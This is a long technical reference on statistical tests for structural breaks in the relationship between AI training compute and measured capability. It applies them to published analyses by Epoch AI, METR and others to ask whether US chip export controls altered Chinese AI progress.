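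Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 tests allow for several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, they use the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If that test rejects no breaks, the analyst tests one break against two, two against three, and so on until a test fails to reject. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of five tests, which keeps the overall risk of a false break to about 5%.

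The method needs enough models in every segment. With 60 models and a minimum segment of 15% of the sample, a segment could contain only nine models, from which the analyst must estimate a level and a slope. This sample is far too small to look for five breaks, though two might be feasible if the analyst holds the slope constant.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test is one test suited to gradual change, and it doesn't require the analyst to specify a break date. The analyst takes the models in order of release and predicts each one's score from a line fitted only to earlier models, then divides each prediction error by its expected size and adds the result to a running total. If the relationship is stable, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. If capability at a given level of compute keeps falling, the errors are mostly negative and the total eventually crosses a boundary.

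CUSUM has serious weaknesses here. It refits the line after each model, so the line partly adapts to slow change and the errors shrink. It can also miss a slope break, because scores fall below the old line for large models and rise above it for small ones, and the errors cancel. Casini and Perron warn that for tests of this kind, a larger break can be harder to detect. The test measures the errors relative to the scatter around a single line, and an unmodelled break increases that scatter. In the ten-model example, the error variance is 2 around the two lines but 4.3 around the single line.

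The Nyblom test was designed for coefficients that wander over time. In simulated data from University of Washington lecture notes, it detected a wandering slope, with a statistic of 9.8, and sudden shifts in the mean or slope, with statistics above 13. When only the error variance changed, the statistic was 0.35, close to the 0.33 found with no change. The test does not date a change or show which kind occurred, so it is useful mainly as a first check.

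### A break among the newest models

Trimming prevents the search from placing a break among the newest models. In a sample from October 2020 to October 2026 with steady releases, the search cannot consider break dates after about November 2025. If H200 deliveries began to affect models in August 2026, a standard search could not consider that date until about August 2027.

Chow's article covers the extreme case of a single new observation. The analyst predicts its score from the old line and checks whether the actual score falls within the prediction interval. For a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the line fitted to the five earlier models in the example gives a predicted score of 130, with a 95% interval from 124.3 to 135.7. A score of 126 is compatible with no change. The interval is valid only if the errors follow a normal distribution, and five models are not enough to check that.

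*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) addresses this restriction with a test that works with a small fixed number of new observations, possibly only one. It judges whether the new errors are unusual by comparing them with earlier ones. Hansen's lectures describe the procedure. Suppose there are 25 old models and six new ones. The analyst fits a line to all 31, then calculates how much of the new models' errors a change in the line could explain. The analyst repeats this calculation for each of the 20 runs of six consecutive old models, each time using a line fitted without part of that run. The p-value is the share of these 20 values that are at least as large as the value for the new models.

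With 20 comparisons, the p-value moves in steps of 0.05, so it falls below 0.05 only if the new models are more unusual than every earlier run. The test also assumes that the earlier period was stable. If two chip rules already affected that period, some of the earlier runs will have large errors, and a third change will look less unusual. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extends the approach to regressors with trends, which is closer to the case of training compute.

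### Where model data violate the assumptions

Econometricians developed most of these tests for series with one observation per period and no strong trend, such as quarterly growth. Data on AI models don't fit this description well.

**Irregular releases.** A sample may contain no models for a month and then three sizes of the same model on one day. The analyst can order the models by release date, but a candidate break should never fall between models released together. The share of the sample trimmed from each end should also be measured in models rather than months. If fewer than 15% of the models came out before October 2022, the standard search excludes that date. Averaging the scores by quarter would give a regular series but discard most of the variation in compute within each quarter, which identifies the slope.

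**Trends.** Training compute and capability have both risen over time, but the critical values in Andrews's table assume regressors without a trend. If the trend is steady, the analyst can include release date in the regression and simulate suitable critical values. The problem is more serious if the errors accumulate. New methods usually stay in use, so an unusually good year for algorithms raises the scores of all later models. A straight time trend misses these uneven steps, and the errors around it then behave like a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a new shock.

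A random walk can stay above its trend for years and then below it for years, and two lines will fit that much better than one. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed in *Spurious Break* that an analyst can then find a break near the middle of the sample when none exists, and Bai (1998) proved why in *A Note on Spurious Break*. Allowing more breaks does not help. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) found in *Spurious number of breaks* that the Schwarz criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of breaks, picks too many in such data.

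If a sample's observations are spread evenly from October 2020 to October 2026, its midpoint is October 2023, when the US government announced the second chip rule. A spurious break could therefore fall on one of the most plausible policy dates. A simple check is to start the sample a year earlier and repeat the search, since a spurious break date will tend to move with the midpoint.

A more thorough remedy is to regress the change in capability between a developer's successive models on the change in log compute, which removes the accumulated part of the errors. A slope break is still detectable in this regression, but a level break becomes a single unusual jump for each developer, which is much harder to distinguish from noise. Separate effects for each period can also absorb common shocks if the sample includes models that the controls did not affect.

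**Correlated errors within developers.** Models from one developer share data, staff and training methods, so if one scores above the line, the others probably do too. Suppose a developer releases eight models after the break and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.5. Their average is then only as informative as the average of 1.8 independent models. If a test counts all eight as independent, one developer's good year will look like strong evidence of a break. Developer effects remove any advantage that lasts throughout the sample. To account for the remaining correlation, the analyst can cluster the standard errors by developer. This allows any pattern of correlation within a developer but becomes unreliable when there are few developers.

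**Changing variance.** A chip shortage may widen the scatter around the line. The F test assumes constant variance, so Hansen recommends the Wald version, which can allow a different variance on each side of the date. A change in variance is also worth testing for directly, by squaring the errors from the single line and searching for a break in their average. For US economic growth, this test gives a statistic of 15.96, above the 1% threshold of 12.16, and the estimated variance falls from 14.8 to 4.9 after 1983.

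Changes in compute itself can also distort the test's results. If the export controls reduced Chinese training compute, the distribution of the regressor changed at about the date of interest. Hansen showed in an earlier article, *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, that standard tests cannot distinguish such a change from a change in the relationship. They could indicate a break when developers had only used less compute and the relationship between compute and capability had stayed the same.

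His remedy is the fixed-regressor bootstrap, which works out the critical value from the analyst's own data:

1. Fit the regression without a break and keep each model's error.
2. Leave every model's compute, release date and developer as they are.
3. Replace each score with a random number drawn from a normal distribution, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the size of that model's error.
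4. Run the whole search on these artificial scores and record the largest statistic.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that equal or exceed the real one.

The artificial data have the same shifts in compute and the same uneven variance as the real data, but no break in the relationship between compute and capability. If the artificial data often produce a test statistic as large as the one from the real data, the real statistic is weak evidence of a break.

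Using a bootstrap instead of large-sample tables can reverse a test's conclusion. Hansen tested for a break in seven coefficients of a forecasting equation for US growth and got a maximum test statistic of 27. The p-value was 0.008 from the tables but 0.106 from the bootstrap. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even when tables are available.

The basic version of the bootstrap requires errors that are uncorrelated over time, but the errors for models from the same developer are correlated. One adaptation randomly flips the signs of all of a developer's fitted errors together, which preserves the correlation among them. But five developers allow only 32 combinations of signs, so this does not make up for having too few developers. The bootstrap also does not correct for errors that follow a random walk.

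### What a rejection leaves open

If a test passes all these checks, the analyst can conclude that the estimated coefficients changed, but the true return to compute may still be the same. An estimated slope is the sum of that return and a bias from unmeasured influences that rise or fall with compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points, and developers with large budgets also buy better data, which adds another two. The estimated slope is ten. If a chip shortage leaves some developers with good data but little compute, the link between data quality and compute weakens. If it weakens by half, the slope falls to nine, although compute is as productive as before.

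Casini and Perron advise checking for a change in bias after any rejection, though they expect none in most applications. With chip controls, such a change is a serious possibility because the policy affects which developers can train large models. Checking for it requires data on the omitted variables, such as the quality of training data or the use of distillation, which developers seldom disclose.

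The timing of a break is not enough to identify its cause. A regression fitted only to Chinese models could not distinguish an effect of the second chip rule from the effect of a training method that spread worldwide in the same months.

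## Break tests on trends over time

Most published break tests for AI use trends over time rather than the relationship between capability and training compute. They fit a trend to compute or capability by release date and check whether its slope changes. A change in the compute trend shows that developers began increasing compute faster or slower. A change in the capability trend could come from that or from better methods, because a trend by date combines the two. Both kinds of break show what else changed during the years of the controls, and when, but neither is a break in the compute-capability relationship.

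### Chinese training compute

Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of language models released between 2018 and early January 2025, 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. Each model's compute was among the ten largest in its group at its release. For each group, the analysts compared a single exponential trend with trends that changed growth rate once, with or without a jump at the change. They tried every month that left at least ten models on each side as the date of the change.

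They chose among these fits mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also called the Schwarz criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. If two types of fit had BIC scores within two points of each other, they preferred the one that better predicted models left out of the fitting. If those predictions were nearly equally good, they preferred the simpler fit.

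The preferred Chinese trend changes in October 2021, without a jump. That is a year before the first chip rule and 17 months before the earliest date at which that rule could have affected a released model. The trend outside China has no break. Changing the selection rules moves some of the dates, but none of them to a time after the controls began:

| Selection rule | Chinese break | Chinese growth afterwards | Break elsewhere | Growth elsewhere afterwards |
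|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | October 2021 | 2.9x a year | none | 4.8x a year |
| At least 5 models per segment | October 2021 | 2.9x | late 2019 | 4.4x |
| Lowest BIC only | April 2021, with a jump | 3.5x | December 2019 | 4.3x |

The growth rates are less certain than the order of events. If the analysts track only the largest model in each group since late 2021, they get growth of 3.1x a year for China and 4.2x elsewhere. Over the 39 months from October 2021 to January 2025, the compute gap widened about fivefold at the preferred rates and by a factor of 2.7 at the rates for the largest models. At ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, those factors correspond to about seven and four points.

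Chinese compute was already growing more slowly than compute elsewhere before the chip controls of October 2022, so slower growth afterward does not by itself show that the controls had an effect. They may have prolonged the difference in growth, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up, but the study cannot estimate what would have happened without them.

It also does not rule out a later effect of the controls. It allows at most one break, which it places in 2021, so a smaller change in 2023 or 2024 would appear only as scatter around the second segment. Testing for such a change would require starting the sample in late 2021 or using a method that allows several breaks.

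The analysts also rejected any fit with a downward jump, because they considered a sudden fall in frontier compute implausible. But a sudden loss of chips is one of the few things that could cause such a fall. The top-ten rule also hides losses, because if a shortage halves a developer's training compute, its next model may drop out of the sample instead of lowering the trend line.

A break after the second chip rule is even harder to detect. The rule's window for released models opens in April 2024, which leaves nine months of data. Detecting a break there would require ten Chinese models in that time, but the sample averages seven a year. The study is therefore good evidence that the best-fitting change in Chinese compute growth came before the controls, but it provides only weak evidence about what happened after them.

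### The frontier bends in April 2024

For capability, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the ECI. It fitted a single straight line to their scores by release date, then two lines that had to meet at a break date, trying 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 ECI points a year before it and by 15.5 a year after it. To measure the uncertainty, the analysts resampled the models at random with replacement and repeated the fit. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1. The 90% interval for the break date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months that lies almost entirely within the period in which the first chip rule could have begun to affect releases.

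Faster growth in compute does not obviously explain the bend. Outside China, compute grew 4.8-fold a year, with no break in the preferred fit. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, that growth adds about 6.8 points a year both before and after April 2024. The remaining gain would then have risen from 1.5 to 8.7 points a year. This split is rough because the two samples differ and the compute data stop in January 2025, but it suggests that something other than the amount of training compute changed at the frontier.

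### How strong the evidence for the bend is

Epoch AI compared its two fits using information criteria and did not publish an F statistic. The figures it did publish are enough to work one out. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), like the BIC, combines misfit with a charge for parameters. For a least-squares fit,

AIC = n ln(S / n) + 2k

where S is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of points and k the number of parameters. The single line has k = 2 and an AIC of 48.8. The two-segment fit has k = 4, counting the break date, and an AIC of 43.6.

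1. Subtract the charge for parameters. This leaves 44.8 for the single line and 35.6 for the two segments, a difference of 9.2.
2. Divide by 17 points to get 0.541. The exponential of this is 1.72, so the single line leaves 1.72 times as much squared error.
3. The two-segment fit adds one slope term. With 17 points and three coefficients, 14 residual degrees of freedom remain, so F = (1.72 − 1) × 14, or about 10.

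Refitting both lines to the scores and dates in Epoch AI's table gives the same result, with sums of squared residuals of 237 and 138. Counting the break date as a fitted parameter lowers F to 9.3.

| Threshold at the 5% level | Value |
|---|---|
| Date known in advance, exact for 14 degrees of freedom | 4.6 |
| Date found by searching the middle 70% of the sample | 8.7 |
| Date found by searching the middle 90% | 9.7 |

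The April 2024 date came from a search of the middle 80% of the dates, so the relevant threshold lies between the last two values in the table. An F of 10 narrowly exceeds that threshold, while 9.3 roughly equals it. An F of 10 would be strong evidence if someone had named April 2024 in advance.

Both comparisons are approximate. The thresholds for a searched date assume a large sample. With only 14 degrees of freedom, the threshold for a known date rises by about a fifth, from 3.8 to 4.6. If the thresholds for a searched date rose in the same proportion, they would be 10.4 and 11.7, and the break's test statistic would fall below both. But Andrews derived his values for lines that can separate at the break, while Epoch AI's two lines have to meet. This makes the fits at neighbouring dates more alike, which lowers the threshold. The regressor is also a trend, time itself, so only a simulation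 designed for this case would give the right threshold.

Both thresholds assume that errors are independent of each other, but the running maximum selects scores for being high. If noise in the benchmarks inflates a model's score enough to set a record, the fit excludes every later model that fails to beat it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about five points above the fitted line, and no model beat it for almost a year. Periods with more releases also produce more records, so they count for more in the fit.

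Only six of the 17 records came before the break. Four of those were released within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022, and their index scores range from 104 to 119. The six pre-break models account for 80% of the squared residuals, so the errors do not have the constant variance that the F test assumes. Epoch AI warns that the early scores are uncertain, and the interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the four, runs from 94 to 127. Epoch AI also reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions, which supports the acceleration more than its exact date.

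A gradual acceleration is harder to exclude. Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth. A quadratic curve through the same 17 points has an AIC of about 46.1, worse than the two lines at 43.6 but better than the single line at 48.8. Its extra term has an F of 4.4, just below the 4.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. The data therefore slightly favour a bend over a smooth curve.

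Epoch AI also found that the two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of random redraws of the 17 records and the lower BIC in about 80%. These shares measure how much the apparent bend depends on particular models, not its statistical significance, because the redraws come from data that already contain it. A significance test would need a bootstrap from data with no bend, with records selected in the same way.

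### Reasoning models

A longer analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), avoids some of these difficulties by judging curves on their predictions. It fits eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves include a straight line, a line with a break, several curves that bend smoothly, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

For each measure, the analysts fitted every curve to the early data, predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated. They ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. This method doesn't favor curves with unnecessary bends, because such bends improve the fit to past models but not the predictions. The analysts also tried several ways of choosing the data, including one that interpolates between records so that a burst of releases is not mistaken for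 faster progress, and their conclusions held with each.

The analysts' measures include the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The analysts also built an index from mathematics benchmarks and another from WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools.

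Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, first appeared on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. They started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best and there was no acceleration, although the analysts had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change.

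The analysts don't regard this as proof that step-by-step reasoning caused the change. Developers also started using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer in the same months. For any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

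Other curves lead to quite different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, and finds a smaller error than with METR's exponential. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous, since its model has more parameters. It also measures the error on the data used for the fit. It forecasts a plateau, but the frontier had not levelled off by the summer of 2026, at least on the ECI. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. These trends are based on 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively.

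The best break date in the earlier study is five months before the first reasoning model came out, and the interval for the date ends in August 2024, also before that release. This is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration, but the requirement that the two lines meet could explain it. On 12 September 2024, the new trend for reasoning models is at 137.3, almost five points above the trend for other models, at about 132.6. A fit whose lines must meet cannot jump, so it has to bend earlier to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the two trends cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

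The restriction probably doesn't explain everything, because models without reasoning also began improving faster. The highest score among them rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The scores of the first two models are uncertain by several points, but this rise began before September 2024, so a jump at that date cannot account for it. Requiring the trend lines to meet, rather than letting them jump, moves the apparent date of the change by several months, which is enough to assign it to a different chip rule.

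### A Chinese series on its own

The clearest break anyone has found in these data is the acceleration in the ECI in April 2024. The second chip rule's window opens in the same month, but the match is a coincidence. Epoch AI reports that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and the chip rules did not restrict American developers' purchases.

New methods also soon reached China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴, including the initial training run the two models share. V3 has an ECI score of 133.1, and R1 has a score of 139.7.

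At ten points per tenfold increase, the extra compute explains 0.7 of the 6.6-point gain. The remaining 5.9 points are an upward level break, equivalent to multiplying training compute by almost four. R1 falls well inside the second chip rule's window. A regression on Chinese models with a dummy for that window would include the gain in the estimated effect of the controls, suggesting that scarcity had made Chinese developers more efficient. That may be true, but American developers had made a similar jump four months earlier without a chip ban.

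A simple trend by date can mislead in the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the best score by a Chinese developer rises from 90 in June 2023 to 117 on 2 November 2023, then by about 15 points a year to reach 157 in July 2026. Someone testing this series for a break could easily find a sharp slowdown in November 2023, the month the second chip rule took effect.

The rule cannot have caused the slowdown, since its window did not open for another five months. The slowdown appears because the table leaves out releases from before 2023, and its first Chinese entries are small open models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. The record rose quickly as larger models entered the data, then settled to about the pace of reasoning models at the American frontier. Controlling for training compute would remove much of this false slowdown, but not the jump from reasoning models.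 To account for that jump, the analyst needs models that the export controls did not affect.

### How the scale can make or hide a break

All these slopes are in points on a constructed scale. How far apart the ECI places two models depends on its logistic function, which is a modelling choice. Another S-shaped function could rank the models in the same order with different gaps between them, and so change the ratio of the two slopes, 15.5 to 8.3. Changing the ECI's zero or unit would not affect that ratio, because both slopes would change by the same factor.

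METR's time horizon gives an alternative scale for many of the same models. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula can convert the invented example of a line with a slope of ten:

| Training compute | ECI score | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 8 minutes |
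| 10²⁵ FLOP | 140 | 38 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 150 | 181 minutes |

On the ECI, each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, so there is no break. When capability is measured in minutes, the first increase adds 30 and the second adds 143. If developers trained the two smaller models before the controls and the largest one afterwards, an analyst using minutes would find that the slope had risen almost fivefold.

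The choice of scale can even reverse a break's direction. Suppose the largest model scores only 147 on the ECI, so that the slope on that scale falls from ten to seven. Its time horizon is then about 114 minutes. The second increase in compute adds 76 of those minutes, still far more than the first added, so returns to compute fall on the ECI but rise when measured by time horizon.

This happened with real measurements in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments. On each of eight research tasks, a model proposed experiments, a separate coding system ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

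The researchers scored the same runs in two ways. The first score compares how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same result. Among frontier models, it doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The second score, which compares the quality of the final results, doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

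One plausible explanation is that results improve slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Small gains in quality would then have become large reductions in time as models overtook the expert. The compute here is for running experiments, not training the tested models, but compute-equivalent factors have the same property, because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute where a curve is nearly flat.

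What the scale measures may also have changed near the break. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines how well a single factor explains differences between models on four benchmarks as models are added one at a time. A CUSUM test on the ratio of the first factor's strength to the second's finds a change in early 2024 (p < 0.001). The ratio jumps from about 12 to about 28 when models of GPT-4's generation are added, then gradually declines as the second factor grows.

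The paper points out the weakness of this test. Successive values share all but one of their models, and the p-value comes from shuffling the order of the models, which cannot distinguish a steady trend from a sudden change. But if a second kind of ability did become more important after early 2024, a single index would depend more on which benchmarks it included. New benchmarks that favoured mathematics and coding would raise the scores of models trained for those subjects, and part of the acceleration would come from the choice of benchmarks.

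Agreement between measures is only partly reassuring, because the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon are nearly the same scale, and the mathematics index uses the same logistic function as the ECI. However, the WeirdML index also uses that function and shows no acceleration, so the function alone cannot have produced the acceleration in the others.

Level breaks are less sensitive to the choice of scale when scores before and after a date are compared directly. If models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score lower after the date than models trained with the same compute did before it, they score lower on any scale that ranks them in the same order. With a regression that includes a time trend, the result also depends on how the scale spaces scores. If the trend predicts a rise of six points from better methods and scores rise by three, that may be a shortfall on one scale but not on another that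 spaces scores in that range differently.

For slope breaks, the analyst can compare the two periods at the same score instead of at the same compute. For example, a tenfold increase in compute might have raised a model scoring 130 by ten points before the controls but only by seven points now. Stretching the scale around 130 would change both slopes by nearly the same factor, so their ratio would barely change. This comparison requires models from both periods with similar scores. The smaller models that developers release alongside record-setting ones often meet this requirement, but the record-setting models don't.

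## Regressions across models with period and developer effects

Unlike a trend by date, a regression across many models can distinguish developers that used more compute from those that used it better, because it compares models from different periods that were trained with the same amount of compute. Among published regressions, the one by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to a break test. Most of their 809 models are open models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They left out reasoning models because their data don't include the compute such models use while answering. The outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

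### The log-odds scale

A percentage score cannot rise in a straight line with log compute for long, because it has to stop at 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly, after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can continue in both directions.

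Their estimated slope is 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.192. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 10% to 20%, one of 50% to 69%, or one of 90% to 95%. The results barely changed when Mertens and colleagues replaced their S-shaped function with lopsided versions. The ECI uses the same S-shaped function but combines many benchmarks, so its slopes are in different units.

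### From coefficients to multiples of compute

The fitted equation is

log-odds = −21.1 + 0.789 log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

There are three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The period effects are measured relative to the first. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect. The remaining developers are divided into three groups by the average compute of their models, with one effect per group. The group with the lowest average compute is the baseline for the developer effects.

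As in the earlier example, dividing an effect by the slope and raising 10 to the result gives its compute-equivalent factor, M:

M = 10^(effect / slope)

The effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times the compute to match the average score of a similar model in the last period. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress. The effect for DeepSeek is 0.282, and the same steps give 0.357 and a factor of 2.3.

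| Effect | Estimate | Standard error | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.702 | 0.182 | 7.8 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |

The conversion magnifies uncertainty. DeepSeek's 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.72 in log-odds, so the data are compatible with DeepSeek being anywhere from 0.6 to 8.2 times as efficient as a small developer. This range assumes the slope is known exactly, but the slope's own interval runs from 0.41 to 1.17. With the last period's effect held at 0.692, the lower limit of the slope gives a factor of 47 and the upper limit gives 3.9.

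The DeepSeek estimate is probably also too low. Mertens and colleagues put the company's V3 model at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure. Counting every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model, instead of only those each token uses, would produce a difference of about this size. Overstating training compute (C) makes a developer look less efficient than it is.

### A jump in late 2023 with another cause

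The two period effects are almost equal, so the estimates place all the shared progress between the first and second periods. The boundary between them is October 2023, when the US government announced its second chip rule. A test for a level break at that date would find an upward one, equivalent to nearly eight times the compute.

The rule cannot explain it, because no model released before about April 2024 could have been affected. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) offers a better explanation, based on a break test with a cut-off in November 2023. The researchers, who were not studying chips, chose that date because developers' technical reports began in late 2023 to mention practices that prepare a model for benchmark-style questions, such as adding instructions and answers to its training text.

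Their regression has a dummy for newer models:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, c is the level of log compute at which models start to beat it, N is 1 for models trained after the cut-off, and θ is the level break. They fitted the equation to 56 base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both differences were statistically significant, and moving the cut-off by a few months did not change the findings.

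The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. The level break disappeared on both benchmarks, and the MMLU estimate fell to about half a point below zero.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when it was scored by the most probable continuation, so the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing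 much more.

This interpretation holds only if the extra training left all the models equally prepared, which the researchers assume and cannot check directly. They also found signs of the problem on MMLU-Pro, so it probably explains part of the jump between the first two periods in Mertens and colleagues' regression. However, nobody has repeated the extra training on those 809 models.

Among the 56 models, a model's date can also act as a proxy for its developer's country. Chinese developers trained 7 of the 34 models from before November 2023 and 12 of the 22 from that month or later. A regression on the Chinese models alone could easily have produced a large upward break in November 2023, when the second chip rule took effect.

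The remedy is practical for open models. The extra training took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, and the testing took another 400. The remedy cannot be applied to models whose developers keep the parameters private, which include most of the strongest American models.

### Stability after mid-2024

The period effect barely changed from the middle period to the last, falling by 0.010. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used thousands of models from the same leaderboard to estimate the score that only 2% of models at a given level of compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models released up to June 2024 and tested it on models released in the next three months, then moved forward a quarter at a time until March 2025.

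On MMLU-Pro, the share of new models at or below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, which contains hard mathematics problems, too many new models exceeded the boundary, especially in the first comparison. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also gives more progress in mathematics, a factor of 11 compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. Whether the relationship between compute and capability changed in 2024 therefore depends partly on the benchmark.

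The 98% measure is poor at detecting the kind of break that chip controls might cause. If every new model scored far below the old boundary, the share below it would be 100%, which is only two points above the target and would still count as "within two points". Zhang and colleagues report a second measure of error, which was also stable on MMLU-Pro, but it penalises a boundary that is too high only one forty-ninth as heavily as one that is too low. Their result is good evidence against a general rise in the best MMLU-Pro scores at given compute, but much weaker evidence against a fall.

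### The test for a change in slope

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the slope changed over time. They added a term that lets each later period have its own slope and kept a single slope for all countries. The first period's slope in this version is 0.642, and the standard errors of the two changes are 0.169 and 0.193. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives these intervals:

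| Period | Slope | Change | 95% interval for the change | As a share of 0.642 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to September 2023 | 0.642 | | | |
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.770 | 0.128 | −0.20 to 0.46 | −32% to +72% |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.802 | 0.160 | −0.22 to 0.54 | −34% to +84% |

Neither change is statistically significant, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a shift. That is accurate, but it does not show that the slope stayed the same, because the estimates are compatible with both a fall of a third and a rise of more than four-fifths. The invented slope break in the first section of this reference, a fall of 30% from ten points to seven, lies just inside both intervals.

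Changes of this size would make a large practical difference. If a model scores 50%, a successor with a hundred times the compute would score 78% with the first period's slope, and 70% or 91% with the slopes at the two ends of the last interval. These intervals may also be too narrow, because the standard errors are clustered by developer and a few developers account for much of the spread in compute.

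Even a precise version of this test would say little about the controls, for three reasons.

The sample has no period before the controls. Models released in the first five months of the baseline period were too early to be affected, but the next seven months fall within that rule's window. The test therefore compares later models with a group that may already include affected ones.

Each slope also covers all countries together. Suppose the controls had lowered the slope for Chinese developers by 30%, and that a quarter of the models were Chinese, with the same spread of compute as the rest. The common slope would fall by about 7.5%, or 0.048, which is a quarter of the standard error. Detecting the effect on Chinese developers would require a separate slope for each country in each period.

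Finally, the period boundaries are in the wrong places. The first six of the middle period's nine months come before the second rule could have affected a release, which would dilute any effect in the last three. Comparing the middle period with the last would be more useful, because the second rule could have affected releases throughout the last period. The slope rises by 0.032 between the two periods. Mertens and colleagues did not publish a standard error for that difference, and readers cannot calculate it from the two separate standard errors.

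### What developer effects remove and what they cost

A developer effect absorbs any lasting advantage, including a habit of preparing models for benchmarks, so the regression compares each developer's models only with one another. This keeps these advantages from biasing the estimated slope on compute when the most skilful developers also have the largest budgets.

A drawback of developer effects is that a developer with models on only one side of a date provides no information about a level break at that date. DeepSeek and 01-AI released their first language models in November 2023. If a shortage of chips had made DeepSeek efficient from the start, the regression would treat that efficiency as a permanent trait of DeepSeek.

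Of the 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, only 19 came from developers that trained models both before and after November 2023. There were four such developers: Meta, Stability AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese group behind InternLM. With developer effects, the estimate of a level break would rest on those 19 models, and the estimate of a break specific to China would rest on InternLM's four.

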